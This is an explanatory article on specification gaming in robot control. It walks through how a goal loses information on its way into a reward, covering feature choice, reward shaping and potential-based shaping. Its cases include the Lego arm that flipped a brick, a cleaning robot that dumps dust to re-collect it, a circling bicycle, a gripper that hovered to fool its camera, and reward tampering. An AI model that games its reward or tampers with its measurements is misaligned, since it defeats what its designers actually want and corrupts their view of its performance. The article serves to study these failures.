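# Specification Gaming in Robot Control: How Human Goals Lose Information When They Become a Robot's Objective

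## Robots, objectives and specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the stated objective of a task but misses what the person who set the task wanted. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward. Many robots are prone to specification gaming because engineers now write a numerical objective and let an algorithm search for movements that score well, instead of writing out every movement themselves. The best-scoring movement sometimes does the job in an odd way, and sometimes does not do it at all.

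The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry before there were learning robots. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) compares automatic machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In its industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought such problems arise because people give a machine an incomplete account of the purpose it is meant to serve. He warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He argued from fables and hypothetical cases, and the learning machines he could discuss were game players, including checkers programs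 that outplayed their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

### The vocabulary, with one robot arm

For example, a person might tell a robot arm with a gripper and a camera on a kitchen counter to put the mug on the shelf.

The *state* is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at one moment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future commands, determines how the system will evolve. For the arm, these are the joint angles and speeds, and the position and tilt of the mug and of anything else the arm might hit. The textbook notes that in practice engineers can often leave out variables that are irrelevant to the problem. In its example, software for driving a car through a city may need only position, orientation and velocity, while software for a racing car also needs the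 mechanics of the tyres and suspension. Someone therefore decides which variables are relevant before the robot moves.

An *observation* is the data from the sensors, here a camera image and the joint readings, and it usually contains less information than the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes the hidden state of the world, the observation that comes from it, and the internal state that the robot updates as observations arrive. Authors often simplify by treating all three as one. For the arm, that simplification fails as soon as the gripper blocks the camera's view of the mug.

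An *action* is the command the arm carries out at one time step, such as a torque at each joint. A *policy* is the rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. It may pick a single action or give each possible action a probability.

The *reward* is a single number that arrives at each time step, and it defines the goal as far as the learning algorithm is concerned. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, that is, over one attempt at the task. Most work on robots discounts later rewards:

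G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 when the mug reaches the shelf, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, a delivery at step 50 yields a return of about 0.61 and a delivery at step 100 about 0.37. The discount therefore rewards speed, which the person never asked for. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a paper on refining robot manipulation with reinforcement learning, treats speed as part of the aim and equates a high discounted return with both success and efficiency. That is reasonable if the mug is empty, but less so if it is full, because moving it faster may spill the contents.

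An *optimiser* is any process that searches for behaviour with a high score. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. The robot receives rewards but is never told which action was correct. Evolutionary methods vary a population of policies and keep the best scorers. Planning methods use a model of the world to work out a good sequence of actions in advance.

Specification gaming requires an objective and a search, and not every robot contains an optimiser. Gammelli and colleagues describe the finite state machine, a hand-written scheme of situations and responses, as having no built-in notion of a better or worse action; it only executes its logic. An arm that runs on such a scheme can drop the mug or freeze, but it cannot discover a loophole because it doesn't compare behaviours by score.

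### What counts as gaming, and whose fault it is

Specification gaming is commonly defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", a definition from a group at the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). By then the group had collected around 60 examples, including an arm that was supposed to stack a Lego brick but flipped it over to raise its underside. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, describes how a cleaning robot whose objective was to minimise visible clutter could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

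Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They argue that a reinforcement learning algorithm is meant to find behaviour with a high return, and one that flips the brick has done that. For somebody testing algorithms on a video game, an unforeseen route to a high score is even a good sign. Flipping the brick is a problem only for somebody who wants the bricks stacked. A stronger algorithm would not help, since it might find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, and the weaker one could end up closer to the intended result.

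The argument depends on a broad meaning of "specification". Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards along with the main reward. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, also include the training algorithm, so under their definition a specification failure could still come from the algorithm. The claim remains meaningful if the specification includes everything that defines what the robot should pursue (the reward or formula, the sensors, the training environment and the data) but excludes the search procedure. Data are included because some robots learn without a written reward. In behaviour cloning, as *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) explains, the policy learns to reproduce recorded pairs of states and expert actions, so the recordings replace the reward.

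A problem caused by a faulty specification may be fixable by changing the agent's algorithm instead of the specification. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) concede that judging an agent by a standard it never observes can seem unfair, but they argue that some algorithms can reach the right behaviour from a wrong reward, for example by treating the stated reward as evidence about the true one.

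### What the designer wants and what the designer writes

Kenton and colleagues credit Ortega and Maini (2018) with the terms *ideal specification*, for what the designer intended, and *design specification*, for what the designer implemented.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the difference between an intended goal and an implemented objective with a robot that moves a mug. Ideally, the robot carries the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The implemented objective might reward the robot for keeping some distance from everything else and penalize it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. This replaces "without breaking" with "at a distance from". A robot that keeps its distance usually breaks nothing, but one that stays clear of every other object and then bangs the mug down hard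 enough to crack it receives no penalty. This is an example of *translation loss*, in which a distinction that matters to the intended goal, here between a whole mug and a cracked one, is missing from the specification or wrong in it. The implemented objective is a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for the goal. Rudner and Toner also use the term *revealed specification* for what the system turns out to do once it is running.

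Leike and colleagues made the gap measurable by building small grid-shaped worlds with two scores. The agent receives a reward R, while a performance function R*, hidden from the agent, measures what the experimenters want. They call it a robustness problem when the agent does badly even though R and R* are identical, and a specification problem when the two differ. In one of these worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step, but a box stands in the way. If the agent takes the shorter route, it pushes the box into a spot from which it cannot move it back. A longer route leaves the box recoverable. R does not depend on the box, but R* deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The researchers ran two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on all the worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward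 quite well, but did poorly on R* in the worlds where the two scores differed.

As Leike and colleagues say, the set-up nearly guaranteed that result, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for taking the box into account. The more useful lesson is about R*, which exists as code in the grid world because the experimenters wrote it. For a real task, they point out, it exists only implicitly in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and even the designer cannot access it as a function. Nobody can therefore calculate the difference between a kitchen robot's reward and its score on R*.

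### Three failures that look similar

Specification gaming differs from incompetence in that the robot scores high but still disappoints the person. An arm that fumbles the mug and drops it fails at both the intended goal and the written objective, so its return is low. The difference matters for repairs, because more training or a better model of the physics may well fix fumbling. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that the same fix can backfire on a robot that plans with a biased measure of success, because better predictions let it pursue the wrong thing more competently.

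An agent can learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that received positive reward for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order and negative reward for each wrong visit. During training, a partner that knew the order went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, steering skilfully around obstacles while its reward fell further below zero. When they instead turned its view upside down, the same agent behaved incompetently and got stuck near the edge of the map.

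No reward in that experiment was wrong, which is how such cases are usually told apart from gaming, but the distinction is less clear than it seems. In another of their tests, agents had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. If the training environment is part of the specification, the short episodes were a defect in the specification, and some information about the intended goal was lost. The two failures still differ in how the agent scores when things go wrong. The agent that follows the false guide scores badly on its own reward, whereas a robot that games its reward scores well.

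*Tampering with the reward.* A robot might also interfere with the system that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish interference with the reward function itself from interference with the information that reaches it. The kitchen arm would tamper with the function if it overwrote the program that computes its score, and with the information if it held a photograph of a shelved mug in front of the camera. They exclude ordinary gaming of a reward function from the term. Other authors classify the cases differently. Krakovna and colleagues count avoiding tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The narrow usage of Everitt and colleagues is the most practical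 for robots, since even a flawless formula gives no protection against an arm that can overwrite it. It leaves some borderline cases, such as the simulated gripper that hovered between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues classify this case as gaming, though the gripper was also corrupting the information on which its reward depended.

### Welcome surprises, and the path from instruction to behaviour

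An unexpected solution can be a good one. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board as its 37th move in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to use the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. David Silver of DeepMind, whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, recalls that some Go players suspected an operator's mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and people now study it. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and the flipped brick at the other, but acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

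The search procedure cannot supply one, because it produces both kinds in the same way. Go is an easy case, since the rules define winning and winning was what AlphaGo's makers wanted. The kitchen is harder. Say the engineers expected the arm to take the mug by its handle, and it hooks a finger inside the rim and lifts. With an empty mug on its way to storage, that is a neat shortcut. With a mug of tea for a guest it is a failure, even if the motion and the return are exactly the same. Only the intended goal separates the two, and the intended goal has to pass through several conversions before it can affect what the arm does:

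1. **Instruction:** a person asks for the mug to go on the shelf.
2. **Variables:** engineers, or a learned model, pick quantities to stand for the request, such as the mug's position.
3. **Formula:** a reward or a logical condition over those quantities defines success.
4. **Measurement:** cameras, other sensors or human judges estimate whether the condition holds.
5. **Training environment:** the robot practises, usually in a simulator.
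6. **Optimised behaviour:** the optimiser returns the policy that scored best.

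## Choosing the variables that stand for the instruction

A robot arm cannot act on the words "bring me the coffee" until an engineer or a learned model has replaced them with quantities. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, simulate a seven-joint arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. They record each movement as 21 waypoints and each waypoint as 109 numbers: the arm's joint configuration, the positions of all joints and objects, and the matrices that describe their rotation. One movement therefore takes 2,289 numbers. The reward uses only four quantities per waypoint, which roboticists call *features*:

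- **Laptop:** the horizontal distance from the gripper to the laptop.
- **Table:** the height of the gripper above the table.
- **Human:** the horizontal distance from the gripper to the person.
- **Coffee:** how upright the cup is, from 1 when the gripper's own vertical axis points straight up to 0 when it lies flat.

The reward for a state is a weighted sum of these features,

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + θ₃φ₃(s) + θ₄φ₄(s),

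where each φ is a feature and each θ is a weight for how much the person cares about it. The reward for a whole movement adds this up over the waypoints, so the 2,289 numbers affect it only through four totals.

Those totals omit things a coffee drinker would notice. The "coffee" feature measures the cup's tilt but not how full it is. Adding up the waypoints also hides how the tilt is distributed among them. A cup that is upright at 20 waypoints and on its side at one has a total of 20, and so does a cup that leans by about 18 degrees all the way. The first movement empties the cup onto the table, while the second probably doesn't spill any coffee unless the cup is very full.

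### The person's representation and the robot's

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes this step mathematically. A person and a robot each observe only part of the same state of the world. The person's observations, o_H, come through eyes and ears, while the robot's, o_R, come from its sensors and may include joint angles, camera images and the positions of objects. The person reduces o_H to a description of what matters for the task, φ_H(o_H), and uses it to judge the robot's behaviour. The robot reduces o_R to its own description, φ_R(o_R), and its reward and policy can depend only on that description. The observations used in both descriptions can include past ones as well as the present one.

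Misalignment is the error that remains after the best attempt to recover the person's description from the robot's:

error = min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖²

The sum runs over all sequences of states, and F is a matrix that converts the robot's variables into the person's. Bobu and colleagues restrict the conversion to a matrix because learning a more complicated one could take many human labels. Information that is present but hard to extract therefore counts as misaligned. For example, the coordinates of the cup and the laptop determine the distance between them, but no matrix turns coordinates into a distance. The full measure of alignment also subtracts a penalty for the number of variables in φ_R, because irrelevant variables can correlate with success by chance during training and cause the robot to make mistakes later.

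Bobu and colleagues connect this to reward hacking. In a well-known example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dust it collects dumps the dust out and sweeps it up again. They trace the fault to the representation. It includes the amount of dust collected but not whether the robot has added dust to the floor, so the reward cannot penalise the dumping.

Nobody can calculate the error for a real user, because φ_H is in the user's head, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical way to solve the optimisation. The formula also gives no extra weight to distinctions with serious consequences. A representation could score well across thousands of ordinary states and still fail to distinguish the few in which the coffee is above the laptop.

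### What raw observations, feature sets and embeddings lose

A designer can give the robot its raw sensor data, write a list of features by hand, or use a learned *embedding*. An embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, without anyone assigning a meaning to each number. The table draws on the comparison by Bobu and colleagues.

| Representation | What it drops | What it wrongly adds | Where the human effort goes |
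|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Nothing that the sensors recorded | Accidental patterns in the training data | Collecting task data, sometimes thousands of demonstrations per task |
| Hand-written features | Anything the designer did not think of | Irrelevant features, if the list is too long | Writing and extending the list |
| Learned embedding | Details that its training task did not require | Details that helped only with its training task | Designing the training task or labelling examples |

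The few available measurements suggest that added structure helps only when it is correct. In one study that Bobu and colleagues review, features that people taught a robot one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but when the learned features were noisy, the error was about the same as for raw observations. In another study, embeddings trained on human task data along with other training tasks were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations, but embeddings with too little human supervision did poorly.

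Designers often train an embedding on a substitute task, such as predicting the next image or matching the stages of an activity across videos. Tian, Xu and colleagues argue in *What Matters to You?* (2023) that such tasks leave out the person's view of what matters. They ran two simple simulated tasks inspired by clearing a kitchen counter. A simulated user wanted the robot to stay out of a marked zone in one task and to push objects together in the other. Rewards based on an embedding trained to match stages across 500 demonstrations were high for some behaviour the user disliked. Tian and colleagues instead adjusted the embedding using the user's rankings of videos, 150 sets of three in these tasks. In their illustration of the method, this shifts the robot's attention from its own gripper to the objects and the goal region. A formula generated the rankings, so the experiment doesn't show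 how well the method handles inconsistent answers from people.

Many newer robots get their embeddings from a *vision-language-action model*, a network that learns first from images and text and then from recorded robot movements. The second stage can erase some of what the network learned in the first. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FiberTune* that training on movements penalises the network only when it predicts the wrong action. If a small change Δ in the features changes the predicted action by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of sensitivities, then any change with JΔ = 0 adds almost no penalty. A red block and a green block in the same place require the same reaching movement, so the network can stop distinguishing them. It can also drop a property that will matter only later in the task.

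Lin and colleagues added a training term that keeps those neglected parts of the features close to the features of a separate, frozen vision model. In a simulated benchmark of 1,000 trials, the share in which the robot completed five instructions in a row rose from 61.4% to 72.1%. On a real arm, successful pick-and-place attempts rose from 93 to 100 out of 128, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arm's largest gain was with a green block, a colour absent from the training data, for which successes rose from 15 to 20 out of 32.

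Other work on these models supports this. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that the models lose visual and language knowledge about subjects missing from the robot data. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) found that the features of one model, π₀, gradually lost their grouping by task as it was trained on actions.

### Why two merged states force an error

Suppose an arm's variables are its height above the table, its distance from the person and the tilt of the cup. In state s₁ the cup is above a bare part of the table, and in s₂ it is above an open laptop. If the three variables have the same values in both, then φ_R(s₁) = φ_R(s₂). The person values s₁ at 1 and s₂ at −10.

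Any reward computed from φ_R must give both states the same number, c. Its error is |c − 1| on the first state and |c + 10| on the second. By the triangle inequality,

|c − 1| + |c + 10| ≥ |1 − (−10)| = 11.

Two errors that add up to at least 11 cannot both be smaller than 5.5, so the reward is wrong by at least 5.5 on at least one state. The best choice is c = −4.5, which is wrong by exactly 5.5 on both. For any two values a and b, the unavoidable error is |a − b|/2.

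The proof makes no assumption about how the reward works, so it applies equally to a hand-written formula and to a huge neural network with unlimited training data. It does require φ_R to have the same value in both situations, so φ_R cannot include earlier camera frames that would tell them apart.

Ordinary training would usually produce a larger error on the laptop. If one training state in a hundred has the cup above the laptop, the value of c with the smallest average squared error is (99 × 1 − 10)/100 = 0.89. That is off by 0.11 for bare table and by 10.89 for the laptop. The sizes of these errors depend on the scale of the person's values, but at any scale, a single number can't rank one state above the other. If the route over the laptop is slightly shorter and the reward favours speed, the optimiser will choose it.

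### What later steps can restore

A result from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, extends the point to the rest of the path from instruction to behaviour. Let G be what a particular person wants, Z the specification and B the robot's final behaviour. The mutual information I(G; Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about G. If B depends on G only through Z, the three form a chain G → Z → B, and

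I(G; B) ≤ I(G; Z).

Processing the specification cannot increase the information it carries about the goal. Suppose half of all users mind coffee passing over their laptops and half don't. Which kind of user the robot has is then one bit of information. If every user ends up with the same specification, neither the specification nor the robot's behaviour contains that bit, even with a better simulator or longer training.

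The inequality allows a specification to lose no information, since its two sides can be equal. It also weights all bits equally, whether they concern the laptop or the wallpaper. A robot can also do well by guessing. If nine in ten users want their laptops kept dry, a robot that always avoids laptops will suit nine in ten, even though its behaviour carries no information about which users are the exceptions.

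The condition "only through Z" is where designers have room to act, because a robot can get new information about the goal from a correction or an answer. Merker and colleagues show why it may need to ask even after it has watched people do the task. In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to it while demonstrating. If someone concentrates on keeping the cup level and forgets the laptop, the laptop's β is close to zero and every value of its θ fits the data equally well. The robot cannot tell indifference from distraction.

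Their method has the robot find features that vary widely across the demonstrations, tell the person that it is uncertain how to handle one of them, such as the distance to the laptop, and request more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this kind of request with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 on a normalised scale, which is a small gain. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot simply asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when people first watched what it had learned so far. The experimenters ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the value of asking but not the robot's ability to choose the feature. Merker and colleagues tested that ability only with simulated demonstrators, where choosing features by their variation generally recovered the reward better than choosing them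 at random.

### Does every translation lose information?

Almost every translation of an instruction into variables loses some information, but most of that loss is harmless, and some translations lose nothing that matters to the goal. Someone who asks a robot for coffee doesn't care whether it records the colour of the wallpaper.

The clearest evidence is a proof by Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021). They call a representation *sufficient* for a set of rewards if it merges two states only when both have the same optimal policy, whichever reward in the set applies. A stricter version also requires every action to have the same long-term value in both states. This guarantees that a standard algorithm can learn the optimal policy from the representation.

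They then examine three ways of training a representation. One makes the representation's current value, together with the robot's action, as informative as possible about its next value. They prove that a representation trained this way is sufficient in the strict sense for every reward that depends on the state. It can still discard random noise that is independent from one moment to the next, which none of those tasks needs. The proof assumes ideal conditions, including data that cover every state and a perfect fit.

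The other two training methods can fail, though they sound just as reasonable. One predicts future states without considering the action. In an example with four states, it merges two that require different actions, and the robot earns a reward of 0.5 when 1.0 was possible. The other keeps whatever helps to infer which action the robot took, so it can drop things the robot doesn't control. For example, it could discard the colour of a traffic light, which a car can't control but must know to drive safely.

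A representation guaranteed to suit every possible reward must keep everything that can be predicted, relevant or not, and this brings back many of the problems of raw observations. A smaller representation is safe only for goals that somebody has identified beforehand. A translation therefore loses something important when it merges states that the person would want the robot to treat differently. An engineer may be able to list those states for a narrow task, but nobody can be sure of having listed them all for "bring me the coffee" in an unfamiliar kitchen.

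One response is to let users correct the robot during use. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that a feature list can be incomplete, include irrelevant features or describe something at the wrong level of generality. If a user objects "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a robot that only adds the laptop to its list may next carry the coffee over a phone. The paper's method, FLEX, uses a language model to add the laptop, widen that feature to electronic devices and remove an irrelevant wooden bowl from the list.

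In seven small grid-world tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible reward. A method that could only add features scored 0.59 when the correction required a more general feature. Another method, which started with an exhaustive list of features and removed those that seemed irrelevant, scored as low as 0.43, so a long list is not a safe default either. Each test required a different mix of FLEX's three edits, which gave FLEX an advantage over methods that could make only one. FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal ones, so someone who cares more about an old rug than a new laptop has to say so.

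### When the person has the wrong model of the robot

A person can choose the wrong reward even if the robot's variables match their own. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study cases in which the person and the robot describe the world with the same states but disagree about what the robot's actions do. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up.

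Mechergui and Sreedharan represent what the person wants as a set of expectations about how often the robot should be in particular states, such as never being in an unsafe state. A reward is *human-sufficient* if every behaviour the person thinks it would produce meets those expectations in the person's own model of the task. It is *misspecified* if at least one optimal policy in the robot's model violates an expectation. They prove that in some cases every human-sufficient reward is misspecified.

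The switch example proves that no single "true" reward meets the supervisor's expectations in both models, even though those expectations are the same in both. Suppose the supervisor believes the left switch is safe, but the right one actually is. Any reward the supervisor accepts must make pressing left the best action, which sends the robot to the unsafe state. A reward for pressing right would send it to the safe state, but the supervisor would reject that reward as dangerous.

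This example depends on the formalism attaching reward to an action in a state. The robot cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can only reward one switch or the other. If the supervisor could reward being in the safe state, the confusion about the switches would do no harm.

Even when rewards attach to states, an instruction can omit something the person wants. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* that people leave out steps they believe are unavoidable. A tourist who asks for a route to an art museum may expect to cross the river and see the city centre on the way. The planner's model includes a metro that the tourist doesn't know about, so the planner sends the tourist underground.

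Suppose a person believes that a robot can only move a mug from the table to the shelf by way of the sink, where the mug gets rinsed. The robot can actually put it straight on the shelf, where it stays. Each move takes one step, and at each step the robot receives a discounted reward that depends only on where the mug is. The person has to set a higher reward for the shelf than for the sink, or the robot has no reason to take the mug out of the sink. In the person's model, the robot then rinses the mug and puts it on the shelf, provided the reward is also enough to make it move the mug off the table. In the robot's model, the same reward leads it to put the mug on the shelf unrinsed, because stopping at the sink only delays the higher reward.

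The fix is to add a variable that records whether the mug has been to the sink. Tulli and colleagues' planning method adds a yes-or-no variable like this for each possible unstated step, and each one doubles the number of states the planner must consider. The robot finds out which steps matter by asking people. Tulli and colleagues assume that people can recognise a step they want when the robot names it, even if they could not have listed all of them at the start.

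Mechergui and Sreedharan also have the robot ask questions. Their program lists the states that every optimal policy in the person's model visits, which the person may want the robot to reach, and the states that no optimal policy visits, which the person may want it to avoid. It asks about a state only when the robot cannot satisfy the whole list. In grid worlds of up to 12 by 12 cells, it needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the task, and met every expectation. A simplified form of inverse reward design, which infers the true reward from the stated one, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. However, the program was given the person's mistaken model of the task, and a household robot would first have to discover what its owner wrongly believes about the task.

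## Writing the goal as a reward

After choosing variables to stand for an instruction, a designer has to combine them into a reward. The simplest reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 at every other moment, which researchers call a *sparse* reward. Sutton and Barto favour this approach in the standard text on reinforcement learning, which *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) cites. They advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave out how to achieve it.

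Designers often ignore this advice because a robot that starts out moving at random may never complete the task. Every attempt then scores 0, and the learning algorithm gets no information about which attempts came closer. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for partial progress, which is called *reward shaping*. The robot flipped the Lego brick because of a reward of this kind.

### The Lego stacking experiment

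In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm has six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and the policy sets the speed of each joint and finger. The policy's inputs include the joint angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the bricks' distance from the point where the fingertips would meet. Each attempt lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

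With the sparse reward alone, the arm made no progress on the full task, since random movements almost never lift a brick and set it squarely on another. Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded the stages along the way:

| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
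| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.0 |
| Approach to the brick | Rises smoothly as the fingertips near the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Approach to the stack | Rises smoothly as the grasped brick nears its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The arm receives these rewards at every step when the condition holds, so a policy that stacks reliably can have a return above 100.

When the researchers rewarded only grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm still didn't get beyond grasping. It learned the whole task only when they added the smooth distance terms. Their final stacking policy succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

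### How the arm earned a grasp reward without grasping

The program computed the grasp reward from the height of the brick, without checking whether the fingers were holding it. This relied on the assumption that a height of 3 cm above the table was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In one version of the reward, the program measured height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to get the reward by flipping the brick over.

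Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the DeepMind article that made the case well known, has identified the measured point as the brick's bottom face. This face lies on the table at height zero when the brick is the right way up, and is on top when the brick is upside down. The goal "the arm is holding the brick" had become "the brick is high" and then "this face of the brick is high", which no longer distinguished a lifted brick from an overturned one. Measuring the brick's lowest point would have ruled out the flip, because that point is at height zero whichever way up the brick lies on the table. However, an arm that knocked the brick into the air would still briefly receive a reward.

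The arm received a fixed reward once the brick's bottom face was above 3 cm, according to a correction by Krakovna. Popular retellings, and the wording of the DeepMind article, suggest that the reward grew in proportion to the face's height. The fixed reward makes the flip easier to understand, because extra height earned nothing and flipping the brick was the easiest way to get the face above 3 cm. Under a proportional reward, the arm would have gained more by holding the brick as high as it could reach.

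Popov and colleagues list two other failures from the same design process. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasp reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. They mention all three failures in a single sentence and show examples in a video, but don't report how often each occurred or exactly which reward was in use.

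### Gaming as a stopping point in learning

A rough calculation suggests that flipping the brick was not the best policy under the reward. It ignores discounting and counts only the rewards for grasping (0.25 per step) and stacking (1.0 per step) over a 150-step episode. The timings below are illustrative, not measurements from the experiment.

| Behaviour | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the brick by step 20 and leave it | 0.25 × 130 | 32.5 |
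| Grasp at step 40, stack at step 80 | 0.25 × 40 + 1.0 × 70 | 80 |
| Grasp at step 40, drop the brick at step 80 | 0.25 × 40 | 10 |

A successful stack earns more than twice as much as a flip, but an arm that is still learning usually drops the brick. If its attempts succeed with probability p, they earn 80p + 10(1 − p) points on average, which exceeds the 32.5 points for flipping only when p is above about 0.32. An arm that succeeds one time in ten averages 17 points per attempt, so the learning algorithm makes it flip more often, and it gets less practice at stacking. Discounting with γ = 0.99 raises the threshold to about 0.41 because the reward for flipping comes sooner.

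The same arithmetic applies to the arm that kept holding its brick. Holding the brick from step 40 to the end earns 0.25 × 110 = 27.5, so trying to stack it is worthwhile only if the attempt succeeds at least a quarter of the time. An arm that can already stack would lose only 1.25 points from a five-step gap between the two rewards.

A robot's learning can therefore get stuck on specification gaming even when the reward ranks the intended behaviour higher. Popov and colleagues' comparison supports this, because their arm stopped at grasping even though stacking gave four times as much reward per step. This qualifies the earlier argument that the fault lies in the specification and a stronger algorithm would not help. Here, an algorithm that explored better could have learned to stack without any change to the reward, provided the stacking reward was in place when the arm learned to flip.

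Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid intermediate rewards, which left no grasp reward to exploit. They started each training episode at a random point along the path of a successful stack, so the arm was sometimes only a moment away from finishing. With these starting positions, the sparse reward was enough, and all the training runs produced a reliable policy within a million steps. The drawback is that the method needs successful stacks to begin with. They used a policy they had already trained to produce these, and suggest that a human demonstrator could provide them instead.

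### The circling bicycle and potential-based shaping

A reward for progress can also let a robot collect reward indefinitely by moving in a loop. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated bicycle had to stay upright and ride to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first experiments in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In those experiments, the agent received a reward for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving further from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward on half of each lap and losing none on the other half. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues include in their collection, similarly circled to collect intermediate rewards.

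Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher the closer the bicycle is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Over an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

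[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Over any number of steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel, so the total bonus depends only on the first and last states. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). Every policy starts from the same state and so receives the same bonus, which means the extra rewards cannot change how the policies rank, including which is best.

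In a loop, the last state is the same as the first. Without discounting, a trip from A to B to C and back to A earns

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a move forward earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1. Each forward-and-back pair gains a point, so with unlimited time and no discounting the bicycle can always earn more by delaying its arrival. If the four positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still adds 3 points, but a move back subtracts 3. The pair then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

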